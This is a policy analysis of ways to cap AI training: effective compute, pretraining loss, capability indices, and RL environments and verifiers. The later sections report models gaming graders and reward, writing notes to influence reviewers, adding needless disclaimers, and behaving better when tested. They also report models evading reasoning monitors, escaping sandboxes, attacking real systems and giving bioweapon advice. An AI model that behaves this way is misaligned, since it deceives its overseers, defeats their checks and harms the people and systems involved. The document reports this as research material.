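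A regulator could keep some of the practicality of counting operations by fixing the factor in advance. Suppose it assigns a factor of 4 to all three new methods and caps runs at 14,000 effective GPU-hours. Each developer may then use 3,500 real GPU-hours, which is easy to check. But with those hours, the first method reaches a score of 0.50, the less steep one 0.45 and the one with the higher ceiling 0.58. A factor that followed the results exactly would avoid this inequality, but setting it would require testing the model.

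As a middle course, a developer can fit a curve to the early part of a run and predict the rest. Khatri and colleagues did this for a run of 100,000 GPU-hours using its first 50,000, and the prediction held up well. Such a prediction would warn a developer before it reached a cap, but only after it had started the run.

### The test, the reference method and the starting model

Every efficiency factor depends on the test used to measure it, and can vary widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems, MATH 500, and 3.23-fold on another, the AIME 2024 competition. If a regulator used MATH 500 instead of AIME 2024, it would tighten its limit by a factor more than seven times as large each year.

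Agreement about which models are best doesn't solve this, because a limit that compounds every year requires accurate measurements of how far apart the models are. When Zhu removed benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the yearly price trend moved by 0.49 log points, a factor of about 1.6.

The test also has to fix how long a model may think. The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* discusses how training compute used to be a good proxy for the cost of reaching a given level of performance, but reasoning models can get better results by spending more compute on each answer. If one developer allows 100,000 tokens per question and another allows 10,000, part of the difference in their measured effective compute comes from the token limits.

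The reference method matters because the gap between two methods can widen with scale. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM in 2017 and 2018. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that the Transformer's advantage grows as models get larger, so the factor for the switch depends on the scale. Epoch AI similarly says that DeepSeek-V3's most important innovations work best at scale. A developer that measured its factor in small experiments, which take less compute, could report a number that was too low for the real run. Ho and colleagues assume that the yearly gain is the same at every scale because they lacked the data to test this.

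The starting model causes a problem specific to RL. Each curve describes one model, so RL methods have to be compared from the same starting model. If a better-pretrained model starts at 0.40 in the invented example, it has already passed 0.30 without any RL, and the factor at that score is again infinite. Fixing the starting model avoids this problem but ignores better pretraining, which can make the same RL run far more productive.

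### Adding pretraining and RL together

A limit on the whole training process has to combine two stages that improve a model in different ways. A simple rule would multiply each stage's compute by its own factor and add the results. For example, 5 × 10^24 FLOPs of pretraining with a factor of 3 and 2 × 10^23 FLOPs of RL with a factor of 10 would total 1.7 × 10^25. But adding them assumes that an operation of old-fashioned RL is worth the same as one of old-fashioned pretraining, and the two factors give no basis for that assumption.

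Another approach measures RL by the amount of pretraining compute that would produce the same gain in capability. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 1.77, and o1, its first reasoning model, scores 2.28 at its highest setting. If RL accounted for the whole gap of 0.51, it would be equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by e^(0.51/0.168), or about 21. DeepSeek-R1's RL used 5% as much compute as its pretraining. If the proportion was similar for o1, a plain count of operations would rise by only about 5%.

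The figure of 21 depends heavily on the choice of reference family. It becomes about 13 with the k of the Llama 2 family and about 70 with that of Llama 3.1. Part of the gap also comes from o1's longer thinking on each question. The conversion shows why counting operations understates the effect of RL, but a regulator could not base a cap on a number that changes fivefold with the reference family. Where RL teaches a skill that more pretraining would never produce, the conversion gives no finite number.

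### Effective compute in company safety frameworks

Developers have used effective compute mainly to decide when to test their models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frontier safety frameworks as guidelines in which developers say how and when they will test for dangerous capabilities, and how the results affect training and release. A company that tests too rarely may keep training a model without noticing that it has gained a dangerous capability, so the early frameworks tied the timing of tests to growth in effective compute.

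Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) required an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and also every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2023), a beta version, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

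Each of these intervals could pass within months. Ho and colleagues found that the most capable models gained 0.55 units a year. With their average k, that equals about 26-fold annual growth in effective compute from better methods and larger runs combined. At that pace, OpenAI's interval would last about two and a half months, Anthropic's five, and Google DeepMind's between six and seven. An error in the factor would make a test a few weeks early or late, but under a cap it could determine whether a run was legal.

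Anthropic and Google DeepMind both tracked fine-tuning separately, by elapsed time, which suggests that they did not expect effective compute to capture improvements after pretraining. Anthropic tried to broaden the measure in the second version of its policy, from October 2024. That version defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement equivalent to multiplying the initial model's training compute by K. Any two models that performed equally well on the chosen metric had the same effective compute, even if they did not share a scaling curve. The policy also described how best to measure effective compute as an open research question.

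That version kept the fourfold interval but lengthened the fine-tuning interval from three months to six. Anthropic explained that testing every three months would have forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones and better methods.

The other two companies dropped their multiples in 2025. In its February revision, Google DeepMind promised regular evaluation without specifying a multiple, and its announcement focused on other changes, including security and deceptive alignment, in which a model deliberately undermines human control. In its April revision, OpenAI relied on automated tests that it could run more often. It explained that models were improving more frequently, and increasingly without major new training runs, which is directly relevant to RL. In its third version, from February 2026, Anthropic moved further towards time-based deadlines, with risk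 reports due every three to six months.

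## The case for limiting pretraining loss or measured capability

Effective compute is a measure of results expressed in FLOPs, so a rule could limit the results directly. It could limit pretraining loss, which a developer can measure before RL begins, or the trained model's score on a broad set of tests. OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly over these two options in late 2026, and each published loss figures that laboratories normally keep secret.

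### What pretraining loss measures

A pretrained model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To measure its loss, a developer takes text the model has not seen, looks up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model gave the last three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 (invented numbers), the negative logarithms would be 0.69, 0.22 and 1.61, and the loss would be 0.84. The loss is also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here 2.3, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens.

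OpenAI measures its models' loss on held-out code from its own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November 2026. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and the unreleased model gives it 48%.

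### Pachocki's proposal

OpenAI's chief scientist made the case for limiting pretraining loss on November 22, 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. Predicting text is equivalent to compressing it, because a good predictor can give short codes to likely tokens. Pachocki holds that surprising new capabilities emerge mainly through progress in compression. If so, RL mostly draws on what the model learned in pretraining, and a limit on loss would restrict what RL can draw on.

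Pachocki cites OpenAI's own record, in which a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Extrapolating from this, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. That range includes 0.693, the loss at which a model typically gives the correct token a probability of one half, but there is no known reason for that point to matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A regulator could therefore treat the range as a warning that something may change, but could not use it to decide what to test for.

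The forum post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal at length. By the time anyone first uses a model in this window, developers would have agreed on norms for evaluating such models and for challenging arguments that they are safe. The common limits, based on loss and other measurements, would hold until oversight of AI reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an overseer reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki expects today's auditing methods to get worse as loss falls, and models to get better at noticing when they are being tested. The proposal does not set a number for the first limit, and several OpenAI employees said afterwards that it was not meant to be that specific.

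Loss has some practical advantages. It summarises broad ability in one number, it does not reach a maximum as easily as a benchmark, and a developer can measure it before RL starts, as 机器之心 reports. A developer whose new model exceeded the limit could stop before training it to act as an agent. The measurement also requires no prompts, tools or judgement about how close the model came to its best performance.

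*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses four weaknesses that Pachocki names. The first is that laboratories' figures are hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character file equally well, with a total loss of 240. If one divides the file into 300 tokens and the other into 400, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.60, and the second looks much closer to any limit. Dividing by characters instead gives 0.24 for both. Larsen and colleagues, who belong to the forecasting group AI Futures Project, think a third party could easily build a shared dataset. The third party would have to replace the text regularly, since a model may learn any text that stays public for long.

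The second weakness is that loss has no direct connection to the tests developers base safety decisions on. The third is that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, so nobody knows how much room for progress is left. Larsen and colleagues think these two weaknesses affect only when to apply a limit, and they think AI development should slow down now anyway. The last weakness, which matters most for RL, is that loss does not reflect advances made after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that a model's chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower its perplexity.

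### How a capability index works

To show how much loss misses, someone needs a measure of what models can do after RL. A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The capability scale of Ho and colleagues, which Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index, relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is at the same time:

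expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A program searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores.

This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model scores 12% on an easy benchmark and another scores 12% on a hard one. A third model took both and scored 50% on the easy one and 2% on the hard one. If a is 2 for both benchmarks, the third model's scores imply that the hard benchmark is about two units more difficult, so the second model is about two units more capable than the first. The comparison depends entirely on the model that took both. The index can score a model from any subset of the benchmarks and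 still works when many results are missing, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the method.

Epoch scales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Anthropic has its own version, built from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks are internal, and few results connect them to the public ones, so another page of notes, *Epoch AI*, warns against directly comparing scores from the two versions.

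### Equal loss and unequal capability

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan replied to Pachocki with Anthropic's loss curve and a comparison of loss with Anthropic's index. The table gives those figures as 机器之心 reports them, next to the public scores and uncertainty ranges in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Each company measures loss on its own data, so the Claude and OpenAI losses cannot be compared. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is a common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

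| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's public index (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 (129.0–139.1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 (138.1–143.5) |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9–130.6) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9–143.8) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9–148.9) |
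| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4–139.3) |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concludes loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capability but no upper bound.

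Epoch's public scores rank all seven models in the same order as Anthropic's index, which is not fully independent because it includes public data from Epoch. The ranges for GPT-4.5 and o3 do not overlap. The step from Claude 3.5 to 3.6 Sonnet is weaker evidence, since the range for 3.6 includes 130. Longer thinking explains part of the gap between GPT-4o and the two reasoning models, but a limit on loss would miss that too.

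Loss and capability have moved together more closely in Anthropic's 2026 models. Between Claude Fable 5 and Anthropic's best internal model in November, loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and the index rose from 169.9 to 186.3. But an internal model from August had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a slightly lower index score (175.8 against 177.4). The objection is to using loss as the limit. Kaplan considers it a much better guide to capability than total training compute and thinks it is valuable for research and forecasting.

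### METR's reading of the loss data

OpenAI's figures also show that pretraining loss suddenly began to fall faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the increase in speed at four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

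The pace determines how soon a limit would take effect. At the new rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to the top of Pachocki's window in about two and a half months and to the bottom in four, that is, between February and March 2027. At the old rate, reaching even the top would take almost a year and a half.

The fast rate may not last. gw (2026) argues in the forum thread *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the rate would fall once that research ran out. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, although OpenAI says its held-out dataset is small. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear.

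Capability indices show no matching break in trend in early 2026. Epoch's index began rising 90% faster around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and laboratories put more effort into RL. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, attributes that acceleration to OpenAI's models. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic adopted large-scale RL later. OpenAI's loss barely changed while its index accelerated, and when its loss began to fall quickly, the index stayed on its earlier trend.

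Techkoll reports that a METR research note from December 5 offers a possible explanation. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from producing more tokens before they answer. Improving either raises benchmark scores, and OpenAI's progress may have shifted from using more tokens to predicting text better. The note is a hypothesis and received less review than METR's full reports. If it is right, a loss limit would slow OpenAI more in 2027 than it would have in 2024, because more of the company's progress now comes from pretraining, the stage that loss measures.

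### How much a loss limit would slow progress

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how fast capability would rise if loss stopped falling. The analysis uses 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss in a way that doesn't depend on how the model splits text into tokens, and fitted the Epoch index as a linear function of loss and release date. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (52%, with a range of 35 to 75%) did not require lower loss. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or other data, which weakens the worry that OpenAI's curve is specific to code.

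Ivanov infers that a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress, but is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Under a limit, developers would put more money and staff into RL than the developers of these 19 models did, which would speed up progress at fixed loss. But developers of open models can train on the outputs of stronger closed models, and they would lose that source of improvement if the limit held back the closed models too.

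OpenAI's history suggests that a limit on pretraining loss can still allow a lot of progress. Mowshowitz notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of the company's progress in that time came after pretraining. On Epoch's index, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 in December 2025.

How well a pretraining limit works depends largely on whether RL needs ever better starting models. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for RL alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher fairly efficiently, which could then help build still more capable AI without breaking the limit. They would still welcome even a simple limit that forbids training models with lower loss for a few months, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance. They consider it incomplete but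 not harmful, and think a first common standard could later add rules for RL. They expect it to do less than other proposals for slowing down, partly because companies could keep discovering better methods and save them for later.

### Incentives under a loss limit

Developers could make a model's loss look worse without making the model less useful. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model gives the letter Z a probability of zero and so never outputs it. Because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, a single Z in the test text makes the model's loss infinite, though the model could still be extremely capable.

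A subtler trick is to make the model give 10% of the probability at every step to a token that never occurs in the test text. This multiplies the probability of each correct token by 0.9 and raises the loss by 0.105. On the faster trend that Cotra and colleagues fitted, the model would look about as strong as OpenAI's models from eight months earlier. The developer could remove the useless token in minutes.

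An inspector who read the training code would probably catch either trick. Kaplan's examples, which 机器之心 describes, are harder to classify as cheating. A developer could change how the learning rate (the size of each update) falls at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text. All of these could raise the measured loss without affecting the model's performance after RL. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would lose nothing by making these changes. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could run a short extra round of training to bring out hidden ability, but they worry it may be unclear what counts as gaming. Davidmanheim expects loss to be harder to game than most alternatives, short of deliberate sabotage.

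Kaplan worries more about developers who follow the rule honestly. If a limit restricts only pretraining, a company can take a smaller pretrained model and apply much heavier RL to it. It could even move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage, where the limit doesn't apply. Kaplan thinks this route may be riskier, since strong optimisation magnifies the effect of any flaw in an RL environment.

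The evidence comes from four Claude models that went through post-training together. An automated audit scored how often they misbehaved, with lower scores being better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2, which has the strongest pretraining, scored 2.67. Kaplan attributes this to better pretrained models generalising better from alignment training. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have scored well partly because it behaved better when observed. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and circumstantial, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report.

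Even taken at face value, these scores support only part of the argument. They compare stronger and weaker pretrained models after similar post-training, but Kaplan's prediction is about a weaker model given much more RL. A closer test would be to train a small model with heavy RL and a large one with light RL until both had the same index score, and then audit both.

Pachocki's concern supports the opposite conclusion. OpenAI found that as models' loss falls, they can do more tasks without written reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this finding and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. But monitor models also improve with better pretraining, and Kaplan judges that limiting pretraining while leaving RL unlimited is the greater risk. Neither company has published evidence comparing the two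 risks, so the disagreement is mostly a matter of judgement.

### Limiting the index itself

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measurements of the trained model. One is a general capability score such as the Epoch index. Another is a test of whether the model can evade monitoring. The last is how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how much of the work still involves people. Kaplan proposes tracking all of these for pacing. A regulator could go further and cap the index score.

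A cap on measured capability would cover RL whatever its method, whether the developer used more rollouts, better environments or a new algorithm. It would also cover training on another model's answers. Developers would also have less to gain from moving effort from pretraining to RL, since progress in either stage raises the same score.

The main drawback, as with any limit based on test results, is that a developer may not learn a model is over the cap until after training it. A model needs enough training to use tools and follow instructions before anyone can measure its index score. Under a cap of 180 on Anthropic's index, Fable 5.2 would be legal at 179.4, but the company's internal models from September and November would be over the cap at 181.8 and 186.3, and Anthropic already had both models by the time those scores were known. A developer can test during RL and stop early, as it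 would under a cap on effective compute. If the tests come too late, the rule can still restrict what the developer does with the model. Kaplan links the measurements to a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for developers to wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research.

The index is also imprecise at the frontier. Epoch's range for GPT-5.2 runs from 149.0 to 157.0. By Epoch's method, the best models gain 16.6 points a year, so the range covers almost six months of progress, which is a large error for a cap. Precision also gets harder as models improve, because a benchmark can't separate strong models once they all score close to 100%. The index then depends on a few harder benchmarks, and good ones are becoming scarce in at least one important area. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving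 rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure.

A score also depends on how well testers draw out a model's ability, which researchers call elicitation. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes separate forecasts for low and high elicitation on tests of software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. High elicitation means optimising the prompts, the tools and the program that runs the model as an agent. Anthropic's own comparison has this problem, because Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. A cap would have to specify the tools and the number of tokens a model may use during tests, and both would need updating as better methods appeared.

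Kaplan argues that an index is harder to game than loss, because a developer can lower a model's score only by making the product worse or by lying. This is convincing for models on sale, which anyone can test. But a developer could test an internal model with poor tools and a short token limit, then use it at full strength for its own research. To address this, Kaplan proposes embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access similar to an employee's, and who test unreleased models themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to having them.

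## The case for limiting environments and verifiers

A capability index measures the result of RL, usually after the developer has the model. Environments and verifiers are inputs, so a rule could limit them before training begins, as it could limit operations. They are also more closely tied than operations to the skills the model gains. Depending on the tasks and graders, the same trillion tokens of rollouts could make a model better at fixing bugs, filling in expense reports or breaking into servers.

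Good environments are also hard to replace with more chips. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment companies for Epoch AI in early 2026. They call environments and tasks a key bottleneck for improving models, and they warn that a developer that adds RL compute without varied, high-quality tasks may waste much of it.

None of the pacing proposals from OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Futures Project caps environments or verifiers, so the case for a cap has to be built from related arguments. Larsen and colleagues suggest that a standard for loss could later add rules for RL. Those rules could include a limit on environments, but they don't specify one.

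### Kinds of verifier and their errors

The simplest verifier matches the model's final answer against a stored one. This works for mathematics problems and for searches, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing on a copy of Airbnb's website. Answer matching can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess, and it may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format.

Software tests run the model's program and accept any solution that behaves correctly. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests and earn the same reward, even though some are better engineered. Models can also cheat on some tests. If a developer copies a software project carelessly, the copy's history may include a later version with the bug fixed, and the model can look up the fix.

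A judge model reads a rollout and scores it, which extends RL to work without a single correct answer, such as slides or a report. But the model in training can learn to influence whoever assesses it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Claude Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a version from before the behaviour appeared, losing three days of training, and changed the environments.

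A rubric breaks a judgement into separate criteria. A judge model might award a report two points for giving revenue by region and one for naming its sources. An outsider can inspect a rubric more easily than a judge's overall impression, but the model being trained earns no reward for any quality the rubric leaves out.

All four kinds of verifier sometimes pass wrong attempts, and on hard tasks even a low error rate does a lot of damage. Suppose 2% of attempts at a task are right, and the grader passes every right attempt and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 are right and pass. Of the 980 wrong attempts, 49 pass too. The grader therefore rewards 69 attempts, and 49 of them, or 71%, are wrong. If p is the share of attempts that are right and f is the share of wrong attempts that pass, then

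wrong share of rewarded attempts = f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p))

| Attempts that are right | Grader passes 5% of wrong attempts | Passes 1% | Passes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 31% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 71% | 33% | 5% |
| 0.8% (1 in 128) | 86% | 56% | 11% |

The lower rows are realistic, because several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A grader that works well on easy tasks can therefore become badly misleading when a developer moves on to harder ones. To keep wrong attempts to 10% of those it passes when 2% of all attempts are right, the grader could pass only about 0.23% of wrong attempts.

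The developer would not see the problem in the scores. In the example, the pass rate starts at 6.9%. Suppose all 49 wrong passes use the same trick, and training makes every rewarded behaviour more common in the same proportion. The reported score eventually reaches 100%, but the model uses the trick in 71% of attempts. It solves the task in the other 29%, up from 2% before training, so training with a poor grader can still teach a useful skill. If the task is impossible, every reward goes to a wrong attempt.

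Models find such tricks without being told to look for them. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with built-in loopholes, including one that let models tamper with the reward and one that let them evaluate themselves. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes.

### What a limit could count

The most obvious thing to count is environments, but companies use the word in different ways. Barber and Denain found that some people mean a single software container with one task, while others mean a collection of containers with many tasks. A copy of Excel may support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often has only one. A developer with one copy of Excel and 300 tasks could report either 1 environment or 300.

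Counting tasks would fix part of this. A law could define a task as one prompt with one starting state and one grader. But a program can turn one arithmetic problem into a million by changing the numbers, and a model learns little more from a million such problems than from a thousand. To make counts comparable, a regulator would have to decide when two tasks differ enough to count separately.

Variety is more relevant, since it affects how widely a model can apply its skills. One possible measure is the effective number of categories, which ecologists use for species diversity. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each category's share. A training mix with 60% coding, 20% mathematics and 20% office work has an effective number of 1/(0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04), or about 2.3. If the developer splits coding into bug fixing, web design and data analysis, at 20% each, the same mix has an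 effective number of 5. Companies could therefore compare their figures only if they all used the same list of categories, which someone would have to keep revising as new kinds of work appeared.

Length of task is easier to measure. Developers can record the number of tokens in each rollout, and that number is rising steeply. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, a 2025 essay by Mechanize, a company that builds environments, gives about 20,000 tokens for a typical task in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, and about 100,000 for the tasks then at the frontier of RL. A cap on length would restrict training on long, independent projects, which one company founder called the future direction of the field. However, token counts depend on how a model splits text and how much it writes, so a more concise model could do a longer project within the same cap. The time a skilled person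 needs is a fairer measure between companies, but measuring it requires paying skilled people to attempt the tasks.

The broadest unit to limit is the range of work that a developer can grade automatically. When that range grows, developers can use RL on a new kind of work. Mathematics and coding came first because their answers are easy to check, and Barber and Denain report fast growth in office tasks such as updating customer records. But the range has no clear boundary, because a judge model can give any essay a score, and whether essays count as "gradable" depends on how accurate the score has to be. A better judge model can also widen the range without any new environments. A regulator could publish a list of occupational tasks and set an accuracy requirement for each, but companies would need to test their graders on the same examples to make the results comparable.

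Token length is therefore the easiest of these units to define, but the range of gradable work is most closely tied to what RL can teach, and no single unit meets both criteria well.

### Supply and cost

Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. The word "environment" has no fixed meaning, so the number of tasks could be far higher.

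Spending also indicates the scale. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Most of the prices they heard were between $200 and $2,000 per task, though complex software tasks could cost $20,000. At $200 to $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. The real number would be lower because the money also has to pay for the environments, and tasks sold to only one customer cost four or five times as much.

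A website copy costs about $20,000, and one interviewee said a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack costs around $300,000. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, counted more than 35 companies selling environments and found that OpenAI had bought hundreds of website copies to develop its ChatGPT Agent. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost $6 million, a small sum for a leading AI lab. AI companies also build many environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret.

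Running the tasks can cost more than buying them. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize of about $2,400 in compute per task, the cost of 320 rollouts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens, a price Mechanize took from xAI's Grok 4. Customers pay that price, and it probably overstates the developer's own cost. Mechanize also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that cheap tasks are a false economy. Even so, a developer that pays thousands of dollars to train on a task has good reason to pay for a reliable grader.

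AI is making environments much cheaper to produce. *The Training Grounds* (2026) reports that AutoEnv, a system in which coding agents write new environments, produces them for an average of about $4 each. Other methods start from the answer, so the developer knows it before the model attempts the task. A program can take a finished output and reconstruct a request that would lead to it, or build a network of facts and generate questions that take several steps through it to answer.

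These prices do not measure the quality of the results. A laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain that people often use AI to produce buggy copies of websites, which are useless for training. Several interviewees considered quality control the main constraint on growth. One said it was fairly easy to find experts to write tasks but hard to manage them and check their work. A cap on the number of environments would therefore restrict the part of production that is rapidly getting cheaper. A developer under such a cap would keep its best environments and drop the rest, and might lose little.

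### Why variety and flaws matter in themselves

Environments may also affect what a model tries to do, not only how capable it becomes. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) models mathematically why some traits become more common during RL. It predicts that more varied training, with compute held fixed, favours strategies that work in every environment, such as seeking reward. A reward-seeking model works out what the grader will accept and does that, even if the developer wanted something else.

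A calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Over a million rollouts, a model gets 100,000 attempts at learning each environment's particular skills if there are ten environments, but only 100 if there are 10,000. Working out what the grader rewards can succeed in every environment, so the model gets a million rollouts of practice at that strategy either way. *Physics of RL*, a forum post with a toy model of this process, reaches a similar hypothesis. In the toy model, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, if training is varied enough. The rarer it is, the more variety it needs, and the relation is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales.

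A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its basic form, the equation is

change in average trait = covariance(trait, relative growth)

where relative growth is the factor by which training multiplies the probability of each behaviour. In a small simulation with GRPO, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a trait that tended to occur in high-quality actions became more common as well. A trait that occurred in low-quality actions became rarer, and one that no action had at the start never appeared. If attempts that exploit a grader also tend to ignore instructions, training could make ignoring instructions more common even though no grader rewards it.

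*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) provides some evidence of reward-seeking in a large model. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an RL run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and later versions sided with the grader more often. This supports the idea that RL can produce reward-seeking, but it does not test the effect of variety, because the versions came from a single run and differed in how much training they had received.

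Even if the prediction about variety is right, a cap on variety would hold back useful general skills along with reward-seeking. Careful reasoning and checking one's own work also raise reward in many environments, so varied training should favour them for the same reason. Limiting flaws is better, since a developer can remove a loophole from a grader without making training narrower.

Anthropic reports that flawed environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour, especially environments that a model can cheat in or solve only by cheating. It suspects that they played some part in the 2026 incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems during security tests. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both companies pointed to their RL environments as a source of the problem and paused some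 training.

To test its suspicion, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on making biological weapons. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than the released Claude models that Anthropic tested.

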